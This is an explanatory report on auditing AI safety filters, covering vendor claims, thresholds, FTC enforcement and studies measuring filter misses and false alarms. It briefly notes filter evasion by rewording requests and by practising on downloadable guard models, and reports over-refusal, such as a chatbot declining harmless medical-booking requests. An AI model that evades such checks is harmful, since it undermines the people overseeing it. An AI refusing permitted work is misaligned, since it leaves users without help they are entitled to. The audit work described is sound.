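# Independent auditing of AI content moderation and safety-filter claims

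## What safety filters do and what it means to audit one

A safety filter is software that scores text, images or other content for harm and blocks, masks or flags anything that scores above a set level. Businesses use these filters with AI models, especially chatbots, to catch harmful requests and harmful answers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer filters alongside the models on their cloud platforms, and OpenAI offers one for free. Vendor claims are these companies' statements about what a filter detects, how well it works, or under what conditions. Auditing a filter means checking such claims against criteria written down beforehand.

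Suppose a company runs a homework-help chatbot for teenagers that handles a million messages a day. The company is the business customer, which rents a model and a filter from a vendor and is accountable for what the chatbot does. The teenagers are the end users, who write the messages and read the replies but have no control over the filter. An auditor examines the filter and reports on it. A regulator is the public authority that enforces the law on the vendor, the customer or both.

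### One message from start to finish

When a student types a question, an input filter scores it before the student gets any reply. Bedrock Guardrails, the filter sold by Amazon's cloud business AWS, checks the question against every policy the customer has configured, all in parallel to save time. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that if the question violates even one policy, the student gets a prewritten "blocked" message and the service discards anything the model has produced. If the question passes, an output filter checks the model's answer in the same way, and an answer with no violations reaches the student unchanged.

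AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists masking and a detect mode as alternatives to blocking. Masking replaces a name or an email address with a tag such as {NAME}. It works only for sensitive information, so a customer cannot use it to remove a dangerous sentence from an otherwise useful answer. Detect mode records what the filter found without acting on it.

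OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, leaves blocking to the customer. It returns scores for the user's message and the model's answer, and the customer's code has to check them before showing the answer. If the programmers forget that step, the filter protects no one, however accurate its scores are. When an answer streams word by word, the scores arrive only after the model has finished, and by then the student may have read the whole answer.

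Filters also break down. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the company's filter is offline or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the customer can tell only by checking for an error message in an otherwise normal response. An auditor who tests the filter while it is working will not learn how often this happens, so someone has to count the error messages.

Agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as web search or email, have more places where harm can enter. Microsoft offers checks at four points: the user's input, the agent's request to a tool, the tool's reply, and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview and run only if the customer has configured them, so an agent can have a filter on the user's input but none on the web pages it reads.

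### The filter and the model's own refusals

Most commercial models decline some harmful requests even without a filter, because their makers trained them to. To a student, a refusal by the model and a block by the filter can look identical, but they are separate mechanisms. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the company's filters as a barrier that does not directly influence how the model behaves.

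A customer can often tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal by the form of the response. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three cases for its Claude models. When a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) cuts off an answer, the response carries a "refusal" marker. When an input fails a validation check, the customer gets an error code. When Claude declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic also warns that a classifier's refusal counts as a successful response, so a customer who watches only for errors will miss it. Microsoft, by contrast, returns an error when its filter blocks a prompt.

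Customers do confuse filter blocks with model refusals. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters set to Lowest*, complained on a Microsoft support forum that a chatbot kept refusing harmless requests, such as booking medical appointments, even with the violence and self-harm filters set to their weakest level. One reply blamed a built-in layer that customers can't configure. A Microsoft moderator suggested trying an older model, since the newer ones seemed more restrictive. Moving the service to another data-center region reportedly fixed the problem, but nobody established why. The chatbot returned a polite apology instead of an error, which fits a refusal by the model at least as well as it fits the filter fault that readers with the same problem see in it.

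Testing a whole system doesn't show how much of its safety comes from the filter. Suppose an auditor sends the homework chatbot 1,000 harmful requests and gets harmful answers to only 50. The filter may have stopped 600 requests and the model refused another 350. If the company later switches to a cheaper and more compliant model, that model may answer those 350, even though the filter is as good as before. Auditors can avoid this problem by testing the filter alone, which some vendors make easy. AWS lets customers call its filter without running a model, and OpenAI's moderation service accepts standalone text and images. A flag from OpenAI's filter on a model's output doesn't prove that the model misbehaved, because a refusal that discusses the harmful subject can also set off the filter.

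### Hosted services and guard models

The filters described so far are hosted services, which run on the vendor's computers. The customer has black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the system's internals. The alternative is a guard model, a language model trained to act as a safety filter, often with weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that anyone can download. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. The homework company could run a guard model on its own machines.

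A guard model stays the same until its owner replaces it, so an auditor can test an exact copy, keep it, and repeat the test a year later. A hosted filter can change without the customer doing anything. AWS automatically updates the models behind its filter. OpenAI also plans continuous upgrades, and tells customers who have built rules on its scores that they may need to recalibrate those rules. Google, however, does not change the configurable filter for a model version it has already released. The buyer of a guard model also takes on more work, having to keep it online, choose its thresholds and respond to new attacks, and an attacker can download the same weights and practice on them in private.

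### Categories, scores and thresholds

A filter measures how closely content fits a list of categories that the vendor has defined, not harm in general. OpenAI has 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm instructions and graphic violence. Microsoft has four main ones: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Coverage can vary within a list. Seven of OpenAI's 13 categories, including hate, work only on text, so an image sent without text scores zero in each of these because it was not checked for them.

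A filter assigns content a score in each category, but vendors' scores measure different things. OpenAI's score runs from 0 to 1 and represents the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. Microsoft's score runs from 0 to 7 and measures severity, which Microsoft defines by the consequences of showing the content to someone. Customers can collapse that scale into four levels. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." A filter might give the first a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might find the second worse. The Gemini API settings described there block by probability alone, so rare but very harmful content can get through if the filter gives it a low probability of being unsafe.

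Amazon rates confidence in one product and severity in another. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters that sort content into four confidence levels: none, low, medium and high. AWS's *Score definitions*, written for a newer service that returns only scores, defines the number as a severity score and states that it does not measure the model's certainty.

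The threshold is the score or severity level at which the filter acts. Lowering it catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless content. In one of Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm content, someone whose friend has died by suicide describes thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. Microsoft's default threshold is medium, so this message would reach the model. At the low threshold, the filter would block it, and a grieving teenager who sent it would get an error message or a canned reply. Whether blocking the message is right depends on what the chatbot can do for such a student, which the detection score doesn't measure.

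The same setting name can mean opposite things in different products. Amazon's "High" is a filter strength and blocks the most content, while Microsoft's "High" is a severity threshold and blocks the least, because only the most severe content reaches it. Microsoft's own labels also conflict. Its newer documentation calls the "Low" threshold the least restrictive, although that threshold flags everything from low severity upward. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, written for the older version of the product, calls the same behavior the strictest. An auditor should record what a setting does ("blocks medium severity and above") rather than its name.

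### Who sets what

The vendor writes the category definitions, trains the models and chooses the defaults, which vary widely between vendors. Microsoft filters all four main harms at medium severity in both prompts and answers unless the customer changes the setting. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because it considers the models safe enough for most uses without them. Customers cannot change some protections, such as Google's block on content that endangers children.

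The customer usually sets the threshold for each category and the action that follows. Vendors may restrict the most permissive options. For example, any Microsoft customer can adjust the thresholds for the four main harms, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn those filters off or have them annotate without blocking. With the scores-only service described in AWS's *Concepts*, the customer also chooses which checks to run on each call.

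Settings can also override one another. In Microsoft's system, an agent's settings fully replace those of the underlying model, so an agent can have lax filters even when its model's filters are strict. A programmer can override the standing configuration by specifying a different one for a single request. Customers also have a reason to use fewer controls, because Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. It suggests that high-volume customers start with only the essential ones.

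Sometimes another company stands between the model provider and the user. Miro, which makes online whiteboard software, lets its business customers choose Strict, Default or Minimal moderation for its AI features. If a customer connects its own model provider, Miro ignores the chosen level for that connection. An administrator who had already picked Strict might reasonably believe it still applies.

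A claim about "the filter" is therefore incomplete without the version, the thresholds, the checkpoints and the action. The homework company may learn little about its own chatbot from a vendor's figure for its default settings, even if that figure is accurate.

### Four outcomes and five measures

Every message is either harmful or harmless under the definition the audit adopts, and the filter either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented figures for one day at the homework company.

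| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (10,000 messages) | Caught: 9,000 | Missed: 1,000 |
| Harmless (990,000 messages) | Falsely flagged: 9,900 | Correctly passed: 980,100 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 1%. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches, here 90%. The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that get through, here 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

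People often confuse the false-alarm rate with precision. A false-alarm rate of 1% doesn't mean that nearly every flag is right. In this example, precision is a little under half, because there are so many more harmless messages that 1% of them outnumbers the harmful messages caught. A vendor could truthfully advertise either the false-alarm rate or the precision.

The company also can't fill in this table from its own records. Reviewers can read the flagged messages and separate the real catches from the false alarms. But the 1,000 misses are mixed in, unlabeled, with the 980,100 messages the filter correctly passed, and finding them takes a deliberate search.

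The rows also depend on who defines harm. Microsoft's definitions give a picture of a "No Hate Speech" campaign as an example of low-severity hate content. If the company sets its threshold to low and the filter blocks that picture, most teachers would call it a false alarm, but Microsoft could fairly count it as a catch.

### Who does the checking

The vendor tests the filter first. It knows the system best and can run tests that nobody else can, but it also chooses the examples, labels and settings, and it has a product to sell. Its tests may also not match the customer's traffic. Microsoft, for example, trained and tested its text filters for the four main harms in eight languages, and tells customers to do their own testing.

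A customer's test uses the customer's settings and, ideally, messages like those its users send. Amazon's detect mode suits this well because it lets the filter score live traffic without blocking anyone. To confirm that its default filters are active, Microsoft suggests sending one prompt that should trigger them and seeing whether they respond. This much weaker check shows that the filter is on, but a filter with a 60% miss rate could pass it.

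In a third-party audit, a body that neither sells nor buys the system examines it against stated criteria. The auditor has less reason to favor a particular result, though it may depend on the vendor for access and on the vendor or the buyer for its fee.

The word "audit" is used loosely in this field, so it helps to check what the auditor actually did. The security company Trend Micro, for example, publishes an "Audit" procedure for Amazon's filters that checks every guardrail, version and region in a customer's account for any category set below medium strength. This is useful for catching careless configuration, but it sends no harmful messages through the filter and so yields no detection rate.

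A certificate is an assessment body's statement that an organization or product met a named standard at a given time. Its value depends on its date and on what the standard requires, which may be good paperwork rather than a low miss rate. If a hosted filter updates itself, the software certified in January may differ from the software that checks a student's message in June.

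## Reading the vendor's documents and restating claims so that they can be tested

The first step in an audit is to read what the vendor has published, such as product pages, technical documentation and reports of its own tests. These documents are reliable on matters the vendor decides. Microsoft chooses the categories its filter looks for, so its list of them is authoritative. The same is true of the settings a customer can change, the intended uses and the languages the vendor tested. Admitted limits are also fairly trustworthy, since a seller has little reason to invent weaknesses. But the filter may have other limits that the vendor doesn't mention, perhaps because it never looked for them.

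A vendor's documents can't show how well a filter works on a particular customer's traffic. The homework company's vendor, for example, has never tested its filter on the students' messages. The vendor's published figures may describe an older version, and figures from ordinary examples are a poor guide to how well the filter works against a student who keeps rewording a request until it gets through. An auditor has to test for these things. Many claims are too vague to test as written, so someone first has to restate them as statements that a test could prove wrong.

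### Admitted limits and a missing number

Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety, its standalone filtering service, contains no accuracy figure. Microsoft writes that there is "no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" because performance depends on the customer's use and data. That is true, and giving no figure is better than advertising one number to everyone, but it leaves no performance claim to check. Microsoft could have published separate results for each category and language and described the test sets, so that customers could judge which of them came closest to their own case.

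The note is more useful on the filter's limits. Microsoft lists eight languages (English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese) and warns that the filter might miss harmful content in languages outside its training and testing. Microsoft's catalog page for the same product, *Azure AI Content Safety*, advertises more than 100 languages. Both can be true if the filter accepts text in more than 100 languages but Microsoft tested it in eight. If some of the students write in Polish or Arabic, the homework company should treat the filter's performance on their messages as unknown.

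Microsoft also sets a limit of 1,000 characters per request and notes that shorter texts give more accurate results. A three-page essay might have 9,000 characters, so the company's programmers would have to split it into at least nine pieces. The filter could then miss a passage that is harmful only when read with an earlier one.

Auditors need to check the vendor's intended uses against the filter's categories. Microsoft suggests using the filter to screen out fake product reviews and limit misinformation in news comments, but a fake review of a toaster falls under none of the filter's four standard categories. A customer can create a custom category for such content but must supply the definition and examples.

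Microsoft describes hate as attacks that refer to attributes such as race, religion or ability status. It then gives "you are an idiot" as an example of harmful content that the filter correctly flags as hate, at severity 2 (low). An auditor working from the definition could reasonably label that sentence a general insult rather than hate, and count the flag as a false alarm. At the medium threshold, the default for the filters on Microsoft's hosted models, the filter wouldn't block severity 2 content anyway. The auditor and the company have to agree on how to label such cases before they see any results.

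Microsoft recommends using the filter to support human judgment, not to replace it. In the invented figures for the homework company, the filter flags 18,900 messages a day. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take nearly 160 hours, or about 20 people working eight-hour shifts. If the company blocks messages automatically instead, it is going against Microsoft's advice, and the auditor should record that.

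In the note, Microsoft also sensibly advises customers to test on real data before launch, measure both kinds of error, and check whether errors fall more heavily on particular groups. It suggests starting with 50 texts or images per category, enough to expose a gross fault but too few to measure an error rate precisely. Microsoft advises customers who find errors to check the content against its definitions first. They can then try changing the thresholds, adding a blocklist of forbidden terms or creating a custom category, and should report any problems that remain. Each of these changes produces a different system, so an auditor can't assume that earlier results still apply.

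The note's text dates from November 2024. By August 2026, the product page had become Microsoft's *Foundry Safety*, although Microsoft still listed Azure AI Content Safety among its transparency documents a month later. A buyer should ask Microsoft to confirm in writing whether the languages and size limits in the note still apply.

### The 88% claim, part by part

AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, advertises safeguards that help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content, which can include both text and images. The figure dates back to at least March 28, 2025, when AWS used it to launch the image filter in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025). Neither page identifies a test set, a threshold or a false-alarm rate.

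The words "up to" make the claim almost impossible to refute. If an auditor finds that the filter blocks 60% of harmful images, AWS can reply that this is within "up to 88%." Only a result above 88% would contradict the claim, and that result would favor AWS. The 88% figure might come from the best of the filter's six categories, its strongest setting, or the most favorable of several test sets.

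The missing false-alarm rate is just as serious, because a filter that blocked every image would catch 100% of the harmful ones. The 88% figure may not even be a detection rate. AWS presented it on its news blog as accuracy, which is the share of all items, harmful and harmless, that a filter classifies correctly. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless items, a filter could reach 88% accuracy by catching 80% of the harmful items and wrongly blocking 4% of the harmless ones, or by catching 96% and wrongly blocking 20%. At the homework company, where 1% of messages are harmful, a filter that never blocked anything would be 99% accurate.

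AWS also claims "up to 99% accuracy" on its product page for a separate safeguard, which checks a model's answers for factual errors against rules drawn from the customer's own documents. This claim does not apply to the detection of harmful content.

A testable claim has eight parts: the system version, settings, content, language, measure, result, uncertainty and date. The middle column below uses invented figures to show what the homework company might ask its filter to achieve. The last column shows which of the eight parts AWS's claim includes.

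| Part | Invented claim for the homework company | AWS's 88% claim |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Bedrock Guardrails image and text filters, Oregon region, as running on the test dates | Product named; version blank |
| Settings | Every category at High, applied to students' messages | Blank |
| Content | 2,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless messages with photos, labeled by two teachers | "Harmful multi modal content"; source, number of items and labeling method blank |
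| Language | English, including text inside the photos | Blank |
| Measure | Detection rate and false-alarm rate | Share blocked in one place, accuracy in another; false-alarm rate blank |
| Result | At least 85% detected, at most 1% falsely flagged | "Up to 88%"; average and worst category blank |
| Uncertainty | A range around each rate, showing how far chance could have moved it | Blank |
| Date | February 1–5, 2027 | Announced March 28, 2025; test date blank |

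Written out as a sentence, the Amazon claim looks like this:

> On (date blank), Bedrock Guardrails (version blank), with its filters set to (strength blank), blocked up to 88% (average and margin of error blank) of (number blank) harmful items in (language blank) from (source blank). It wrongly blocked (share blank) of harmless items.

The homework company can send that sentence to AWS and ask it to fill in the gaps. AWS may well have the answers but not have published them. If AWS won't provide them, the company should give the 88% no weight in its decision.

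The technical documentation shows why even the blanks that look fussy are needed. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* lists the image filter as generally available in four regions and as a preview in others, including Ohio, Ireland and London. A company in Dublin that uses its nearest region might therefore be buying a preview. The filter also doesn't support images with embedded video.

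The version of the filter matters too. AWS automatically updates the models behind the filter, but in April 2026, more than a year after the launch, it was still advertising the 88% figure. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a second way to call the filter, added in June, that lets customers run separate checks for different attacks on the model's instructions. Customers who use this interface have even less reason to rely on the 88% figure, which predates it.

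### How a test set can flatter a filter

The software company Copyleaks fills in far more of the template. Its report on its text filter (Copyleaks, 2025) gives the version (V1), the test date (June 2025), the language (English) and the number of texts (120,000, half of which violated its policies). Two of its teams built separate test sets without sharing data. On the smaller set, of 20,000 texts, the filter caught 98.48% of the violating texts and wrongly flagged 3 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Copyleaks also ran filters from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google on the same texts and reported that its own filter had an advantage of 4% to 30% "across key metrics."

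The 99.23% accuracy that Copyleaks reports matches the 152 misses and 3 false alarms in 20,000 texts. But both teams worked for Copyleaks, and several of their choices probably made the results better than a customer should expect.

The test set's even split between harmful and harmless texts inflates precision. The invented filter would have a precision of almost 99% on an evenly split test set, but at the homework company's 1% base rate, slightly under half of its flags are correct. Copyleaks's precision would fall much less, from 99.97% to about 97%, because its reported false-alarm rate is so low, so the split alone doesn't discredit the result. A buyer can ignore the precision and accuracy figures and look at the detection and false-alarm rates, which don't depend on the split.

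Excluding unclear cases is a bigger problem. Copyleaks kept a text only if two outside language models agreed on it and its status was "100% definitive." One would expect a filter to make most of its mistakes on the borderline texts this discards, and teenagers write plenty of them, in dark jokes, slang and violent short stories. Requiring two language models to agree also removes texts that are difficult for such models, and these may well be difficult for an AI filter too. Copyleaks argues that the exclusion removes subjectivity and makes the comparison with rivals fairer. This argument has some merit, because if two teachers can't agree on whether a joke is harassment, it seems arbitrary to mark a filter wrong for either answer.

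Suppose 2% of the homework company's harmless messages are borderline and the filter wrongly flags a quarter of them. That adds 4,950 false alarms a day and cuts precision from about 97% to about 65%, even if every figure Copyleaks published is correct. Copyleaks doesn't report how many texts it discarded or how its filter handled them, though it could have kept them and scored them separately.

Copyleaks also weakened its comparison with rivals by judging every filter against Copyleaks's own 11 categories. These include profanity, drug use and cybersecurity, none of which is among Microsoft's four. If a text's only objectionable content is a swear word, Copyleaks counts it as a violation and marks Microsoft's filter as having missed it, even though the filter wasn't designed to catch profanity. Copyleaks's cybersecurity category covers "content related to computer security," including discussions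 of hacking. A student's question about how a firewall works would fit that definition, so the homework company might regard some of the catches Copyleaks counts as correct as false alarms.

Copyleaks also ran its rivals at their default thresholds. It gives the cutoff for Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, as 0.50, but states no threshold for OpenAI, Microsoft or its own filter. Microsoft's default is unclear because the Transparency Note mentions a default level only for the Studio, a web tool for trying out the filter.

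Testing at the default settings shows what customers get if they change nothing. It doesn't show which filter is best at telling harmful texts from harmless ones, because a rival with a high detection rate and many false alarms may just have a lower threshold. A better comparison would adjust every filter until each wrongly flagged the same share of harmless texts, say 1%, and then compare detection rates. Copyleaks also reports a combined score that gives precision more weight than detection. A company that worries most about missing a message from a suicidal teenager would want detection to count more.

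The texts came from social media, news articles, old literature and edge cases that Copyleaks generated, so the results may not carry over to chatbot conversations. Copyleaks acknowledges that the filter processes each passage separately, without using earlier ones. If a student asks about a medicine and three messages later asks "how much of it is dangerous?", the filter can't connect "it" to the medicine.

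The report therefore supports a narrower claim than its summary suggests. An auditor could test the claim that in June 2025, under Copyleaks's own definitions, version V1 caught 98.48% of clear-cut violations in a set of English passages and wrongly flagged 0.03% of clearly harmless passages. Showing whether the filter beats its rivals would take independent tests, which exist for some of these vendors.

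### When US law requires evidence

A company that advertises a performance figure in the United States must already have evidence for it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces this rule under section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2025 it applied the rule to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the agency alleged that Workado's accuracy claim was false or misleading, or lacked support when the company made it. Under the last of these grounds, a vendor can break the law by advertising a figure without evidence, even if later tests confirm it.

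Workado advertised that its AI-text detector was 98.3% accurate and had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis to recognize machine-written academic text. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took the 98.3% figure from the results the students published online for academic text, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

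The numbers were real, but they came from a different kind of text. A homework company takes a similar risk if it relies on a filter's results from social media posts.

The FTC was also somewhat careless with the figures. Its April 2025 press release gave 53% as the detector's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, and an official compared it to a coin toss. But the complaint shows that 53.2% is a detection rate, meaning the share of AI-written text the detector caught. If it comes from the same test as the 74.5% accuracy, and that test was evenly split between AI and human writing, the detector wrongly flagged only about 4% of human writing, while a coin toss would flag half. The detector was still far worse than advertised, but its main fault was missing AI text.

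Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. The *Decision and Order* imposes no fine, but each later violation could cost Workado up to $53,088. It forbids Workado to make claims about how well its AI detectors work unless the company has "competent and reliable evidence." The order defines this as evidence such as tests that qualified people conduct objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate.

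That definition leaves much open for AI products. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), judged that the standards were still developing and would probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. The order's record-keeping rules are more concrete. Workado must keep its test plans and data, the proportions of each type of content, its steps to keep training examples out of the test, and its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected use. It must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims. The order binds only Workado, but an auditor could ask any filter vendor for the same records.

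The FTC has since turned to much larger companies. On October 14, 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for potential consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). With the marketing materials and internal records, the agency could compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. On October 26 it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it has sent such demands to people at other AI companies (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic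 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

These are investigations, and the FTC hasn't publicly accused either company of making a false claim about a filter. But as Curi noted, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

None of this gives the homework company a right to see a vendor's evidence. The FTC's draft order would have required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order dropped that provision, although one clause still refers to it by name. Two advocacy groups also asked the agency to require independent testing, but it declined, saying the order already addressed the problem. AWS may therefore have excellent evidence for its 88% figure and still have no general duty to show it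 to a customer. The homework company can ask for the test records before it signs a contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

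## Deciding whether an outside audit is needed

If a vendor won't supply the details missing from its claim, the homework company can trust the claim anyway, test the filter itself, or pay an outsider to test it. Hiring an outsider usually costs the most, so the company needs a reason to do it.

The usual reason for an outside audit is that the vendor knows more than the buyer and profits from a good result. The vendor can mislead without lying, for instance by running ten tests and advertising only the best result. Even a scrupulous vendor tests for an average customer, because it can't build a new test set for every buyer.

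These are reasons for suspicion, but they don't show that filters perform worse than their makers claim. Four academic studies from 2025 give some evidence, mostly about hate speech.

### Five services and five million queries

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. With only black-box access, they sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated the main experiments.

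The texts came from four existing collections with labels for hateful and harmless content. Civil Comments contains long reader comments, and HateXplain contains short posts. The hate in both is mostly explicit. SBIC and ToxiGen contain more implicit hate, which demeans a group without using slurs or threats. One ToxiGen sentence ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. Each cell below gives the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate.

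| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
| OpenAI moderation | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | 33% / 6% |
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |

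One entry looks wrong. Hartmann and colleagues report 70% accuracy for OpenAI on ToxiGen, but half of the texts were hateful, so OpenAI's two error rates imply an accuracy of about 81%. If the accuracy and the false-alarm rate are right, OpenAI missed about 54% of the hateful texts, not 33%.

The variation across each row matters more to a buyer than the ranking of the services. Perspective missed 21% of the hateful texts in one collection and 75% in another.

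Jigsaw reports an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for its Perspective filter. AUC is the chance that a filter scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw published, but 0.83, 0.74 and 0.70 on the other three datasets. Jigsaw's claim was accurate for text like its own, but it would have misled a customer whose users wrote like the people in HateXplain.

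Some of these errors come from where the threshold was set. On ToxiGen, Perspective raised almost no false alarms and had a respectable AUC of 0.83, so it would have caught much more toxic text with a lower threshold. On HateXplain, Google's service had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance, so no threshold would have made it accurate.

To find out why the services failed, the researchers swapped the names of groups in otherwise identical sentences. The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the corresponding word for the majority group. The researchers also masked individual words to see which ones affected the score. Names of groups made harmless texts more likely to be flagged, while cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful texts get through. A service can rely on names so heavily that it flags harmless and hateful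 texts alike. ToxiGen has 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400.

Two of the researchers then classified about 2,000 errors by hand. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the explanations they recorded for misses, depending on the service. For false alarms, counter-speech (replies that challenge hate and often repeat some of it) made up 6% to 9% of the explanations, and slurs that a group has reclaimed made up as much as 10%. The two researchers also disagreed with the original label in up to 13% of cases and were unsure about many more, so some of the errors in the table were made by the people who labeled the texts.

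### Twitch's filter for live chat

AutoMod screens the messages that viewers post during broadcasts on the streaming site Twitch. To test it, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, set up private channels and had bots post over 107,000 comments from four datasets. With further experiments, the total came to around 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025. Twitch kept banning the bots, and the team went through 30 developer accounts.

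With its hate-speech filters at their strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. Even among the SBIC comments that every annotator had called offensive, it caught 19%. On the two datasets of implicit hate, it caught 6% and 7%.

Researchers took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed, none containing a slur, and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110, which suggests it had missed the originals because they contained no slurs.

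AutoMod also blocked harmless messages, including 16% of those in the main datasets. Twitch's guidelines allow otherwise forbidden terms when someone clearly means them in an empowering way. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write harmless sentences around them, including educational and empowering ones. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Those figures don't describe educational speech in general, since the researchers chose phrases likely to trigger the filter. But a student who quotes an ugly phrase from a novel to discuss its racism could be blocked in the same way.

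AutoMod also judged each message in isolation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones. Some other messages, mostly ones with slurs, never reached AutoMod, probably because another Twitch filter caught them. The results therefore don't cleanly separate AutoMod from the rest of Twitch's moderation.

### Harmless text about identity

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) examined only false alarms. The researchers tested Perspective, OpenAI's and Google's services, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's general model Claude, which they instructed to act as a moderator. They used about 544,000 short texts, such as comments and tweets, and about 24,000 longer ones, mostly plots of films and television episodes. They marked which texts concerned any of nine identity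 groups.

A group's ratio is its false-alarm rate divided by the overall rate, so a ratio of 1 means that the filter treats the group like everyone else. Most services had at least one group with a ratio of two or three. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 3% of all harmless longer texts, but five times that share of those about men. Claude wrongly flagged 8% overall and 25% of those about men. Perspective came closest to equal treatment. Its worst ratio, calculated from scores instead of flags, was 1.58, for short texts about LGBT people. Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, has worked on this problem for years, which suggests that other vendors could reduce it too.

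The services often flagged texts for stereotypical reasons. They tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions as hate. A student who asks for help with an essay about her own disability might therefore get a canned reply about suicide.

The film plots are especially relevant to a homework chatbot. Proebsting and colleagues counted a plot as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for 13-year-olds. They read 50 of each service's mistakes on the longer texts. Violence was the most common theme for four of the five services, often from shootings and action scenes. For Llama Guard, 34 of the 50 mistakes had no obvious theme and mostly looked innocuous.

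These labels have the same weakness as the ones Copyleaks used to compare itself with rivals. The services follow different policies, and some check for drugs and weapons, which the people who labeled the older datasets did not. That may partly explain why Claude flagged about 60% of the short texts labeled harmless.

A vendor that tests its filter only on template sentences, in which only the name of the group changes, could honestly report that it had fixed a bias that remains in other texts. OpenAI had trained its filter on such sentences. The filter wrongly flagged texts about non-Christian religions at a tenth of the overall rate on a dataset of templates, but at more than twice the overall rate on the short texts as a whole.

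### Seven systems, one set of sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), a University of Pennsylvania study, compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most of the sentences joined "all" or "some" to one of 125 groups and one of 55 hateful phrases, sometimes followed by a call to act. The rest were neutral or positive. The systems were Perspective, the moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

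Mistral's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.94, while Perspective gave them 0.51. The gap between services could be wider for particular groups. Sentences attacking "woke people", for example, averaged 0.94 from Mistral's service and 0.42 from OpenAI's.

The conclusion that the choice of system "fundamentally determines" the outcome is stronger than these averages support. The scores measure different things on different scales, and the customer sets the threshold. If a customer blocks everything above 0.4, scores of 0.42 and 0.94 lead to the same action. A low score for attacks on "woke people" may also reflect a policy that protects races and religions but not political opinions.

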